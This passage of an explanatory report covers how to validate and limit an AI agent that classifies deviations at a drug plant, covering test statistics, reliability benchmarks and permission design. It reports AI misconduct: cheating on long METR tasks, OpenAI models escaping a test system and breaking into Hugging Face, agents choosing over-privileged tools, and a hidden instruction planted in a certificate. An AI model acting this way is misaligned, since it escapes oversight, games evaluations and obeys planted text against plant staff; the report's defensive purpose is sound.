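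In a simulation, the agent works in a copy of the plant's software, and the testers can watch how it handles a missing page or a search tool that returns nothing. This is a good way to discover possible failures, but it doesn't show how often they would happen in the factory, because the testers decide how often pages go missing.

Pooled live cases seem the best of these sources, supplemented by planted cases for dangerous events that hardly ever occur. The plant should report the results from each source separately. Adding 121 planted cases to 300 old ones would give the required total of 421, but the calculation would no longer describe any real stream of deviations.

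### Which errors count?

An agent that called every deviation critical would never miss a critical one, so the plant also needs a criterion for false alarms. It has 1,470 non-critical deviations a year. If staff and agent are discordant on 5% of them, meaning that only one of the two raises a false alarm, about 1,314 cases are enough to test for a margin of 2 points. The plant collects that many in eleven months, whereas the corresponding test on critical deviations, where errors are more dangerous, takes 88 years at 10% discordance.

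A single score that weights both errors by severity is useful for choosing between two agents that have each met both criteria, but it should not let an agent make up for missed hazards with fewer false alarms. Suppose that staff miss three critical deviations a year and raise 150 false alarms, and the agent misses four and raises 20. If a miss counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, the staff score 3 × 100 + 150 = 450 and the agent scores 420, so the agent is better. If a miss counts 200 times as much, the staff score 750 and the agent 820, so the staff are better. The ranking changes at a weight of 130, and nobody can say whether the right weight is above or below that. The European Medicines Agency similarly advises companies with drugs that are less effective but more tolerable to demonstrate efficacy and the advantage in tolerability separately.

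Calling a critical deviation "major" is a less serious miss than calling it "minor", because a deviation called "major" still gets a root-cause investigation. The plant could set its strictest limit on critical deviations called "minor" and a looser one on those called "major".

An average can also hide poor performance on one type of deviation. Suppose that staff recognise 90% of critical deviations of every type. The agent recognises 228 of 240 that involve equipment (95%) and 42 of 60 that involve materials (70%). Its total is 270 of 300 (90%), the same as theirs, but a plant with frequent material problems would be worse off with it. PIC/S lets companies set separate criteria for subgroups, which they can define by site, equipment or product as well as by severity.

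It also expects every subgroup to be large enough for adequate statistical confidence, which is very hard to achieve for rare events. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, for drug side effects, that the rule of three applies to subgroups as well. If an agent misses nothing in 300 cases but only 40 of them concern the plant's most potent medicine, its miss rate for that medicine could still be as high as 7.5%. Each additional subgroup also gives a good agent another chance to fail by bad luck. With five subgroups, each large enough to give 90% power, an agent as good as the staff in all of them would pass all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The plant should probably set separate criteria only for the few subgroups where it has a particular reason to expect trouble, and should set them before it sees any results.

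### Cases the agent has not seen

A test measures an agent's ability only if the agent hasn't had access to the answers. The PIC/S draft annex has a section on this, which bars anyone from using the test data to develop or train the model. The company must either collect the test data after training has finished or set them aside before it starts. If the data are set aside beforehand, the developers must never have had access to them, an audit trail must record who opens or changes them, and no copies may exist elsewhere. The company must also record which test data it used, when and how often, because a team that adjusts its model after every failed test gradually fits the model to the test. Anyone who wants to exclude a case must justify it in writing.

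The draft also covers models from suppliers, whose documentation the company should have and review. But it does not discuss what a language model may have been trained on before the company bought it. Regulators' published examples are of little use as test cases, because the model has probably been trained on them. Even the plant's confidential records may be in the training data, because an employee may have pasted an old investigation into a public chatbot, or a consultant may have published a disguised version of it.

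The agent's search tool is a more likely source of leaks. If the plant tests the agent on a dryer fault from 2023 and gives it access to the current database, the most similar case the agent can find is the record of that same fault, including the class that staff assigned. Later records may also reveal the answer, for instance a CAPA that refers back to the deviation. Even a plant that meets every requirement on training data would need to restore the database to its state on the day of each event.

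To look for memorised cases, the plant could change one decisive fact in an old report, such as moving an expiry date from the day after use to the day before. If the agent still gives the original class, it may be relying on a memorised case. The plant could also compare the agent's scores on deviations from before and after the model's training cutoff. A large drop on the later ones would suggest memorisation, though newer cases may be harder. No such check can prove that a model has not seen a case. Only deviations that occur after the plant has frozen the model are certain to be absent from its training data, and the plant gets just 30 critical ones a year.

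### Old cases, live cases and trials

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a way to decide how much evidence an agent needs. Their framework is for clinical development rather than manufacturing, and most of them work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA or NVIDIA, companies with a commercial interest in such agents. They rate an agent's autonomy from 1 to 10 and multiply the rating by factors for reversibility, transparency and possible effects on patients. An agent that creates tasks by itself, as the deviation agent does when it opens a CAPA, rates 7. If its actions are partly reversible, its reasoning partly explainable and its effect on patients indirect, the score is 7 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 13.7, which counts as high risk. If the plant regards classification as a safety-critical action, the agent is rated "critical", the top category, whatever its score. The result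 therefore depends mostly on whether the plant regards classification as safety-critical, and Burugupalli and colleagues call their multipliers illustrative.

As evidence, they list historical comparisons, simulated and adversarial scenarios, and expert judgement where there is no agreed right answer. They also want companies to examine the steps by which an agent reached its answer, separately from how accurately it classifies. There is little evidence so far, and a review they cite found only seven eligible studies of agents in healthcare, most exploratory or based on simulation.

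A retrospective test, in which staff and the agent classify old deviations, is the cheapest kind of study and the easiest to repeat. It can show that the agent classifies finished records about as well as people do. But a finished record contains facts that nobody knew on the first day, when the agent will have to classify the deviation from perhaps a few sentences and a temperature trace. Restoring the records to their first-day state helps only if the system has kept the early drafts.

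Shadow operation avoids this problem. The plant runs the agent on live cases, but people make the decisions and the agent's outputs have no effect. Companies that want to replace a laboratory test with real-time release testing similarly run both methods in parallel. The agent receives each report when the staff do, in the same unfinished state, and it can't have seen the answer because there isn't one yet. The staff should not see the agent's output, for the reason given earlier.

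Shadow operation also exposes mistakes that would stay hidden if the agent acted alone. When the agent wrongly calls a deviation minor, the staff may still investigate the root cause and discover how serious the event was. The main limitation is the small number of critical cases. Even if the agent recognised all 30 in a year, the plant could exclude only miss rates above 9.5%, which is about the rate at which its staff miss them. Shadow operation also doesn't show how colleagues will behave once the agent's decisions count, for instance how a "minor" label will affect the people who review the batch record.

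To measure whether the agent saves time, the plant would need a controlled trial. It would assign deviations at random either to the agent, whose decisions take effect, or to the usual process, and compare the results. Suppose that records take 30 days to close on average, with a standard deviation of 15 days. To detect a saving of 3 days with the same error rates as before, the plant would need about 526 deviations in each group, which it would collect in less than nine months. Investigators who handle both groups may start to work as the agent does, which would make the difference between the groups harder to detect. To limit this, the plant could assign whole production lines or weeks instead, but it would then need more deviations.

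A trial could not show whether the agent is at least as good at handling critical deviations. Each group would have 15 a year and need 757 for a 5-point margin, so the trial would last about 50 years, and an unproven agent would handle half of the plant's most dangerous events throughout. It would make more sense to leave critical deviations out, but a person would then have to read all 1,500 reports to identify them before random assignment. The trial would therefore measure how the agent performs when a person screens the reports first.

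## What must be tested besides the agent's final answers?

The tests described so far compare the agent's classification with a reference answer, so they show little about how the agent reached its classification. To learn how, the plant has to examine the trajectory, which is the full sequence of searches, choices, tool calls and actions the agent makes on one task.

Drapeau's agent, which returned five relevant past events but left out the most important one, shows why an agent's searches must be tested too. At the invented plant, a similar failure could begin when the dryer runs hot for twenty minutes. The agent finds five earlier dryer faults, all harmless, but misses a sixth from eight years ago, when staff still called the machine a "fluid bed". That time, the tablets dissolved too slowly and the batch had to be destroyed. The agent classifies the new fault as minor and cites its five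 cases correctly, so a reviewer who checks every citation finds no mistake.

The plant needs to test the agent's searches of old records as well as its classifications. Bad searches can lead to wrong classifications, but the plant has only 30 critical deviations a year, too few to rely on the error rate alone to reveal the problem. The agent searches old records for all 1,500 deviations, so evidence about its searches builds up fifty times as fast. The reference answers may also contain the same mistake as the agent's if the expert panel worked from the same incomplete file. Even when the classification is right, an investigator looking for the root cause may start from the agent's incomplete list.

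### Scoring each step

Drapeau asks whether an agent searched every relevant event, used the correct revision of a procedure and escalated what it should have. Tool calls and hand-offs can go wrong too. The plant could score five parts of each trajectory:

| Step | What to score | Error that a good report could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Share of relevant past records found | The "fluid bed" record is missing |
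| Choice of procedure | Whether the agent used the version in force on the day | It applied last year's temperature limit, which was five degrees higher |
| Tool use | Whether each call was permitted and had the right parameters | It read the temperature trace of the neighbouring dryer |
| Hand-off | Whether the next person or program received everything needed | The investigator never learns that a second batch was in the dryer |
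| Stopping to ask | Whether the agent stopped when it should have, and how often it stopped needlessly | Six minutes of the trace are missing and the agent assumed they were normal |

The agent's search is the hardest part to score, because nobody knows which of the plant's 15,000 records from the past ten years are relevant to a given deviation. The plant could test the agent on old investigations in which staff eventually found the relevant records, or add invented records to a test copy of the database. It could also have several people search independently and combine their results.

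An average would be a poor measure here, because an agent that finds five of six records scores 83% whichever record is missing. The plant should therefore count decisive records separately. To identify them, it can give the agent the missing record and run the case again. If the classification changes from minor to major, the record was decisive.

The plant shouldn't require one fixed sequence of steps, since it rarely matters whether the agent reads the temperature trace before or after it searches. But without a fixed sequence, someone has to judge each trajectory. If an expert needs 20 minutes for each, judging the 421 cases of the earlier test would take about 140 hours, or 1,400 if each case were run ten times. A second language model could do some of this scoring, but Drapeau warns that two agents built on the same model or search system may miss the same things. For example, if both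 search only for "dryer", the second won't find what the first missed.

### The VITAL framework

Burugupalli and colleagues make the trajectory, alongside the final output, the thing that a company validates. The risk score described in the previous section is the first part of their framework, VITAL, which stands for Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence. It has four layers:

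1. Frame the context and risk. The company states what the agent is for, which data it may use, which decisions it influences, what it must not do and when it must hand over to a person.
2. Establish eight groups of controls before testing behaviour. These include narrow tool permissions, supplier oversight, and logs from which someone can reconstruct a run.
3. Validate behaviour in five areas: reasoning and planning, tool use, retrieval, coordination within and between agents, and interaction with people.
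4. Document the evidence in ten categories, from the statement of intended use to test results, a monitoring plan and a register of outside suppliers.

A supplement adds a short record of the decision, listing the claims on which approval depends, the unfavourable findings, and the changes that would reopen the decision. This may be the most useful part for the invented plant. For example, if approval depends on the claim that the agent finds every decisive record in the test set, replacing the search software would reopen the decision.

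The framework draws on 113 publications, a comparison of existing regulations and standards (including draft Annex 22), and interviews with 18 specialists. The comparison found that these documents cover intended use, risk and data governance fairly well, but do not specify how to limit an agent's autonomy or reconstruct what it did. The interviewees stressed that a system can produce a wrong result even when each component works correctly. In one example, which involves ranking hospitals for a clinical trial, one component correctly reads the trial protocol and another correctly retrieves past enrolment. The ranking is still misleading because the hand-off between them omits the hospitals' current capacity.

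Burugupalli and colleagues applied VITAL to four uses in clinical development. Two are based on agents that AstraZeneca has built, and two are illustrations. For each use, they determined a risk category and the tests it would require. They acknowledge that these examples do not show how well VITAL works as a validation method. When they reduced the spread of the multipliers in the risk score, three of the four uses dropped to a lower category. They plan to evaluate the framework over 12–18 months on three to five systems at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. Among other things, they may measure how often independent assessors choose the same risk category and what share of specified failures the tests detect. Nobody yet knows whether agents that satisfy VITAL make fewer mistakes.

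### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to handle a deviation and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the agent succeeds in 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of cases. To succeed in 99% of cases, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time (0.99^(1/20) ≈ 0.9995), or make about one error in 2,000 steps.

Real agents can do better or worse than this calculation predicts. An agent that noticed and repaired half of its errors would succeed about 90% of the time (0.995^20). Errors may also cluster. An agent that misreads the dryer's number may then fetch the wrong trace and the wrong maintenance history, so three errors spoil one case instead of three. But if the plant tests each step separately with correct inputs, it will not see how later steps handle an earlier mistake. They may turn it into a coherent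 but wrong report.

The plant has to test whole runs as well as single steps. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that across 23,392 such runs, reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks became longer and more complex. A plant that has tested its agent only on short, simple deviations cannot assume that the agent will be only slightly less reliable on difficult ones.

### Running the same deviation again

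An agent with a 95% chance of handling a particular deviation correctly has about a 66% chance of doing so in every one of eight independent runs (0.95^8). This calculation assumes the same 95% chance in every run, so it can be badly wrong when 95% is an average over different deviations.

Suppose two agents sort deviations into "minor" and "serious", and both are right 95% of the time. One is erratic and has a 95% chance of being right on each deviation. The other is consistent and is always right on 95% of deviations and always wrong on the other 5%.

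| Out of 1,500 deviations | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in a single run | 75 | 75 |
| Right in all of eight runs | 995 | 1,425 |
| Two runs disagree | about 143 | 0 |
| Two runs agree on the wrong class | about 4 | 75 |

The consistent agent looks much better over eight runs, but its errors are harder to find because it repeats them, so running it twice would not reveal them. The plant could run the erratic agent twice on every deviation and have a person review the 143 or so on which the runs disagree, which would leave about four errors.

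Actual agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. METR, a research nonprofit, tests AI agents mainly on software tasks and normally runs each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, also notes that repeated runs often aren't independent.

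Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how to calculate repeated success correctly. The tester estimates it for each task first and only then averages over tasks. If an agent succeeds in C of N runs on one task, the estimated chance that it would succeed in k out of k runs is

(number of ways to choose k of the C successful runs) / (number of ways to choose k of all N runs)

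Suppose the agent classifies the dryer fault correctly in nine runs out of ten. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and nine of them avoid the failure, so the estimated chance that eight runs all succeed is 9/45 = 20%. The shortcut of calculating 0.9^8 gives 43%. This shortcut is too high on average because it assumes the tester could draw the same successful run several times.

Repeated runs also don't replace new cases. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error of the average success rate, a measure of its uncertainty, was 7.3 percentage points when they accounted for the grouping of runs by task, but appeared to be only 2.5 points when they treated the 400 runs as separate tasks. At the invented plant, ten runs on each of 30 critical deviations would give 300 results, but these wouldn't meet the earlier test's requirement of 299 cases without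 a miss because they would cover only 30 deviations. A perfect score would prove no more than a year of shadow operation without a miss would.

### Current measurements of reliability

The broadest published comparison is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail on purpose.

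Over those two years, accuracy rose considerably but reliability improved only a little, and less on the general tasks than on the customer service tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

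Their consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that fails every time scores 1, the maximum. A high score therefore means that a plant can predict how the agent will do, which is useful only alongside the agent's accuracy.

METR's figures show how much the length of task an agent can handle depends on the success rate required. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the same for four successes out of five. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that took its values from METR's data file in October 2026, gives these examples:

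| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

All these values are uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for the 80% horizon runs from 27 to 170 minutes, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would be closer to what a factory needs. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

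METR also provides the clearest evidence that an agent can get a good final score despite behaving badly during the run. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours that had counted as successes and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. For a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither number.

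None of these tests involves a deviation, a batch record or any other factory quality task, and published reliability measurements on such work seem to be lacking. The closest tests use business tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after additional training on tasks such as retail, insurance and banking support. On 104 banking tasks, average success rose from 48% to 62%, but the observed success rate fell on 28 of them. Some of those falls may be due to chance, but a plant that replaces its agent with a version that scores higher on average should still compare the two case by case.

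Burugupalli and colleagues give four conditions for reusing evidence from another test: it should concern a similar use, involve the same configuration of model, data and tools, still be current, and bear on the specific claim the company wants to support. General benchmarks fail at least the first two for a deviation agent. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas classifying a deviation may depend on knowing that the night shift records cleaning times differently. The difference could also favour the agent, since a narrow, repetitive job may be easier to do reliably than a wide range of software tasks. Benchmarks can help the plant decide which model to try first, but they can't give it an error rate for its own use.

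### Must identical inputs give identical outputs?

The draft European annex would keep models that may give different answers to the same input out of critical work, and there are practical reasons for doing so. GMP Insiders' *Annex 22 Draft*, from a trade website, calls predictability essential because GMP depends on reproducibility and control. If a deterministic model classifies a test case correctly once, it will always classify that case correctly, so one run is enough. After an error, an investigator can rerun the record and see the same error. If the answer to an old test case changes, staff know that something in the system has changed. Rabanser and colleagues note that flight software and reactor protection systems also have to respond deterministically.

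An agent can handle a deviation acceptably in several ways, which is a reason to allow some variation in its behavior. Burugupalli and colleagues conclude from their literature review that exact repetition of wording or steps is not always a suitable criterion. They would instead test whether the consequential results stay stable and whether the agent keeps within its limits.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) offers some support. In 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks such as scheduling and data retrieval, agents were right 90% of the time where they used the same tools in the same order from run to run, compared with 61% where the sequence varied. Variation in the arguments, the details an agent passes to a tool, had no significant relation to correctness, and the paper calls it benign. But a result from 19 tasks doesn't show that such variation is always harmless. Search terms are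 arguments too, and in the dryer example the choice between "dryer" and "fluid bed" determines whether the agent finds the decisive record.

Language models are also hard to make deterministic. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero wherever a model allowed it. Results still varied between runs. They attribute such variation to causes like rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. A plant that ran the model on its own machines, one record at a time, could probably remove some of this variation.

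Even complete determinism would not guarantee consistent classifications, because the plant will hardly ever receive the same deviation report twice. One operator might write that the dryer "ran hot for 20 minutes", while another might describe the same event as "inlet air exceeded its limit from 14:10 to 14:30". A deterministic model could classify the first report as minor and the second as major, and still give identical outputs for identical inputs. This is a real risk for agents, since Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions, although the newest ones did somewhat better.

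Bounded variation therefore seems sufficient for validation if the plant sets the bounds in advance and tests them. The agent's wording and the order of its searches could vary, but its classification, the procedure version and the decisive records should stay the same across repeated runs and rewordings of the same event. Testing this takes far more runs than testing a deterministic model. If the agent gets a particular deviation wrong in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing the error at least once is only about 65% in ten runs and reaches 95% at 29 runs. The plant would also have to keep a complete log of every live run, because it could not count on reproducing an error afterwards.

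### Stress tests

PIC/S asks a company to describe all common and rare variations in a model's input and to include them in the test data. Ordinary records contain few rare variations, so the company has to create examples of them.

A test could start with missing data, by deleting six minutes from the dryer's temperature trace or making a search for its past failures return nothing. The agent should report the gap and stop. It would be dangerous for it to treat the empty search as proof that the dryer had never failed. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, most models did nearly as well as before. But Drapeau cites a test called ToolPrivBench in which agents often chose tools with more power than the task required, and did so more often after a temporary tool failure. An agent can therefore finish its task despite a fault but do something it shouldn't along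 the way.

To test how the agent handles contradictory procedures, the plant could give it two documents, both marked as in force, with different temperature limits. The agent should ask which limit applies, because choosing one itself, even the stricter one, would hide from the quality unit that its documents conflict.

Unfamiliar equipment can be used to test whether the agent recognises the limits of its experience. The plant might submit a deviation from a newly installed coating machine with no history in the database. The agent ought to be less confident than usual and mark the case as "undecided". Its confidence can help in choosing which cases to give to a person only if it is higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. An agent that is right on 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated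 but has no discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had mostly improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones.

Documents may also contain text meant to manipulate the agent. A supplier's certificate might include, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to classify any related event as minor. To test this, the plant can submit two versions of a file that differ only in the hidden line and check whether the agent takes the same steps and reaches the same result. There is less evidence on such attacks than on ordinary faults. Rabanser and colleagues left them out, and only 14 of the 113 publications behind VITAL dealt with security, malicious instructions or misuse of tools. Passing the test shows only that the agent withstood the attacks that were tried, which is one reason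 to limit its permissions as well.

The test environment needs checking too. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, exploited a flaw in the test system, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A deviation agent's job is much less risky, but a stress test could still open real CAPAs if the plant's test copy were connected to the real quality system.

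### The agent's own explanations

When testers ask why the agent classified the dryer fault as minor, it may answer that the temperature stayed within the range engineers had studied. That explanation comes from the same model as the classification, so it needs checking too.

The PIC/S draft suggests techniques such as SHAP and LIME for recording which features led to each classification. These techniques estimate how much each input affected a model's output, and people then review whether those features were relevant. On a photograph of a vial, a heat map can show that a model reacted to a bubble instead of a particle. It is less clear how to apply such techniques to an agent that has made twenty decisions, because the input to each decision depends on what the agent did before.

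The plant can test a stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. If the agent's explanation is that it chose "minor" because the temperature stayed within the studied range, testers can raise the temperature above that range in a copy of the record. If the agent still chooses "minor", the temperature probably did not determine the classification, at least not by itself. Testers can also change a fact that the explanation never mentions, such as which shift was working. If the classification then changes over repeated runs, the explanation left out something that affected it. These tests can expose a false explanation, but an explanation that passes them may still be incomplete.

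A log made by the surrounding software is better evidence than the agent's own explanations. Burugupalli and colleagues want it to include the sources retrieved, the agent's intermediate plans, each tool call with its parameters, errors and retries, the versions of the model and agent, and what people did afterwards. The plans help locate where a run went wrong, but the model wrote them, so they need the same caution as its explanations, unlike the tool calls, which record what happened. Drapeau would also document what the agent excluded as well as what it used.

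In the dryer case, the agent could not mention the sixth record in any explanation because it never saw that record. The log would show that the agent had searched only for "dryer", and a tester who knew the machine's old name could repeat the search with "fluid bed".

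## What limits would have to be built around the agent?

No amount of testing will bring the deviation agent's error rate to zero, so the invented plant also has to limit what the agent can do when it is wrong. These limits make up its authority envelope. Drapeau would have the envelope specify which of the six decision rights the agent holds, which systems and data it can reach, which actions need a person's authorisation or are off limits, when the agent must stop, and who remains accountable. For the deviation agent, it might look like this:

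| Part of the envelope | The invented plant's rule |
|---|---|
| May read | Deviations, investigations and CAPAs from all years, procedures with their dates, equipment logs and sensor traces |
| May draft | The list of related cases, the reasons for a class, the text of a CAPA |
| May decide | The class of a new deviation, and which investigator receives it, based on the equipment involved |
| May change | The class and routing fields of an open deviation, and new CAPAs |
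| Must never | Close a deviation or CAPA, release or reject a batch, lower a class that a person assigned, edit or delete what a person recorded, change a procedure, a limit or its own permissions |
| Must stop when | Data are missing, two procedures conflict, the equipment has no history, the event might be critical, or a tool fails twice |
| Accountable person | A named quality manager, with a named deputy |

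The "may decide" row describes what the plant would like the agent to do, but the plant can't safely allow it today because FDA's drug centre wants a person to clear every output first. The envelope also lets the agent raise a class but not lower one that a person has set, since a class that is too high mostly wastes investigators' time.

Drapeau counts the envelope as part of what a company has qualified, along with the person, the agent, its version and its use. If a reviewer has learned to work with an agent that drafts investigations, and the plant then lets the same agent start workflows, the plant needs new evidence even though the software hasn't changed.

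### Least privilege

If the plant's quality director starts the agent under the director's own account, the agent can do whatever the director can, including closing CAPAs and approving procedures. Under the principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Drapeau points out that the director's permissions reflect training, responsibility and accountability, none of which pass to a program the director starts. He cites a preliminary 2025 profile from NIST, the US standards agency, which recommends giving AI systems their own permissions.

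Giving the agent its own narrow account also has practical benefits. If a supplier's certificate contained a hidden instruction to close a CAPA, an agent with the director's permissions could carry it out, but one with a narrow account could not. A shared account would also record the agent's changes under the director's name, so an inspector could not tell which changes the director had made.

The plant might instead leave every tool available and trust the agent to choose the least powerful one that works. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents make this choice. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated tasks in eight fields, including healthcare and databases. Each task can be completed with any of six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful. Each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error on the first call and works on the second,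 while the powerful tools work on the first call. The agent has five turns. A case counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

In one case, an agent enrolling a student in a biology course got an error from the ordinary enrolment tool and switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual constraints. Six of the 11 models made such choices in more than 30% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made such choices more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

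Safety training did not reliably help. After training, one model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of choosing over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Nobody had forbidden the agents to use the powerful tools, so these results show what agents prefer, not whether they break rules. The tasks were simulated and used a few interchangeable tools, whereas the tools in a real quality system may overlap only partly.

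Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated all 544 tasks on eight models to see whether information would help. They labelled each tool with its level of privilege, told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool and retry after failures, or did both. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved most on the last measure, were:

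| Information given to the agent | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Even with both measures, the agent used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks, although any ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The effect of instructions also varies. On another model, Parkinson and colleagues found that the instruction reduced early use from 63.4% to 21.3%, but *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports a smaller fall, from 45.2% to 41.2%, for a similar prompt on the same benchmark.

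OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It is safer for the plant to give the agent no tool for closing CAPAs, so that the limit doesn't depend on the agent's preferences.

### An architecture for regulated settings

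Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, propose a way to combine such limits. They rate a system on two scales of five levels. Autonomy runs from a person commanding every step to a person only monitoring. Agency covers what the system can reach and change, from text that somebody supplies to entries in official records that are costly to undo. When people intervene less, they correct fewer mistakes, so Safin and Balta would restrict agency as autonomy rises. They describe six tactics for adjusting the balance:

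| Tactic | How it works | Possible use at the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The process always pauses at a fixed step | A person confirms the class before the record moves on |
| Escalation | The agent pauses when it judges that it should not continue | The agent finds two conflicting procedures |
| Delegation | The agent passes a narrow task to another agent | Another agent summarises old investigations |
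| Tool provisioning | The company adds or removes tools | The agent has no tool for closing a CAPA |
| Tool fencing | A tool rejects calls outside set limits | The CAPA tool accepts only equipment named in the deviation |
| Write staging | An entry stays a draft until someone commits it | A new CAPA waits before colleagues receive tasks |

In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent at a public body sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. As the classifier improved, the designers dropped a planned checkpoint and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta give no error rates for this system and acknowledge that their framework still needs empirical testing. The example is also closer to the deviation agent's routing task, where the recipient can spot a mistake, than to its classification task.

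### Safeguards in order of action

The agent needs safeguards before, during and after its work. When the report of the hot dryer arrives, an ordinary program can check, before the agent starts, that the temperature trace has a reading for every minute, that the equipment number exists and that the procedure was in force that day. These checks would catch the six missing minutes and the outdated temperature limit from the earlier stress tests. They would miss a complete but incorrect record, such as one where the operator entered the neighbouring dryer's number.

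*AI in GMP*, an article from the consultancy EY, also recommends restricting the agent to a defined set of data sources. This keeps out uncontrolled documents, but a badly chosen restriction can cause errors. If the plant limited searches to the past five years, the agent would miss the decisive "fluid bed" record from eight years ago.

Once the agent starts work, fixed permission rules apply to every tool call. Safin and Balta put these rules in the tool's software, outside the model, so the tool rejects a forbidden call whatever led the model to make it. The plant could set the classification tool to reject a "minor" classification whenever an ingredient's recorded expiry date is earlier than its date of use. It could also cap the number of CAPAs the agent opens in a day, in case the agent gets stuck in a loop. Such rules stop forbidden actions, including those prompted by hidden instructions,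 but they don't stop bad decisions within the limits. The expiry rule would also fail if the date appeared only in a scanned attachment that the tool couldn't read.

A confidence threshold is meant to catch some of those bad decisions. If the agent's confidence falls below the threshold, the software marks the case as "undecided" instead of classifying it. QbD Group's *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22* describes such a threshold as expected under the European draft, while IntuitionLabs describes the undecided outcome only as something to consider.

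Suppose the agent misclassifies three critical deviations a year, and the threshold sends 15% of all reports, or 225 a year, to a person. If the agent's confidence were unrelated to correctness, those 225 reports would include on average 0.45 errors a year, or about one every two years. If its confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong, they might include two of the three. In either case, the threshold would probably not send the dryer fault to a person, because the five harmless precedents would give the agent high confidence.

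An undecided deviation should stay in a hold state, in which it has no class, the agent can take no further action on it, and the batch remains in quarantine. This state must be the default, so that a crash leaves the record on hold instead of half processed. In the tests by Parkinson and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failures. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks under the default prompt, but for a deviation agent, stopping would often be the right response. A hold prevents the plant from treating an unclassified deviation as minor. It doesn't stop the dryer, which may be overheating the next batch, so operators need separate authority to stop the machine.

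The plant then has to make sure somebody resolves the hold. The software could send the case to a named investigator with a time limit, perhaps four hours if the event might be critical and one working day otherwise. If the investigator doesn't respond, the case goes to a deputy and then to the head of quality. It should never revert to the agent's proposed class when time runs out. At 225 cases a year, the investigator would receive about one per working day, but a stricter threshold could easily send more cases than one person can handle.

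Escalation gives difficult cases an owner, but it misses any case that the agent wrongly classifies as easy. The plant should therefore also have ordinary software trigger escalation, for example whenever a deviation involves a sterile product.

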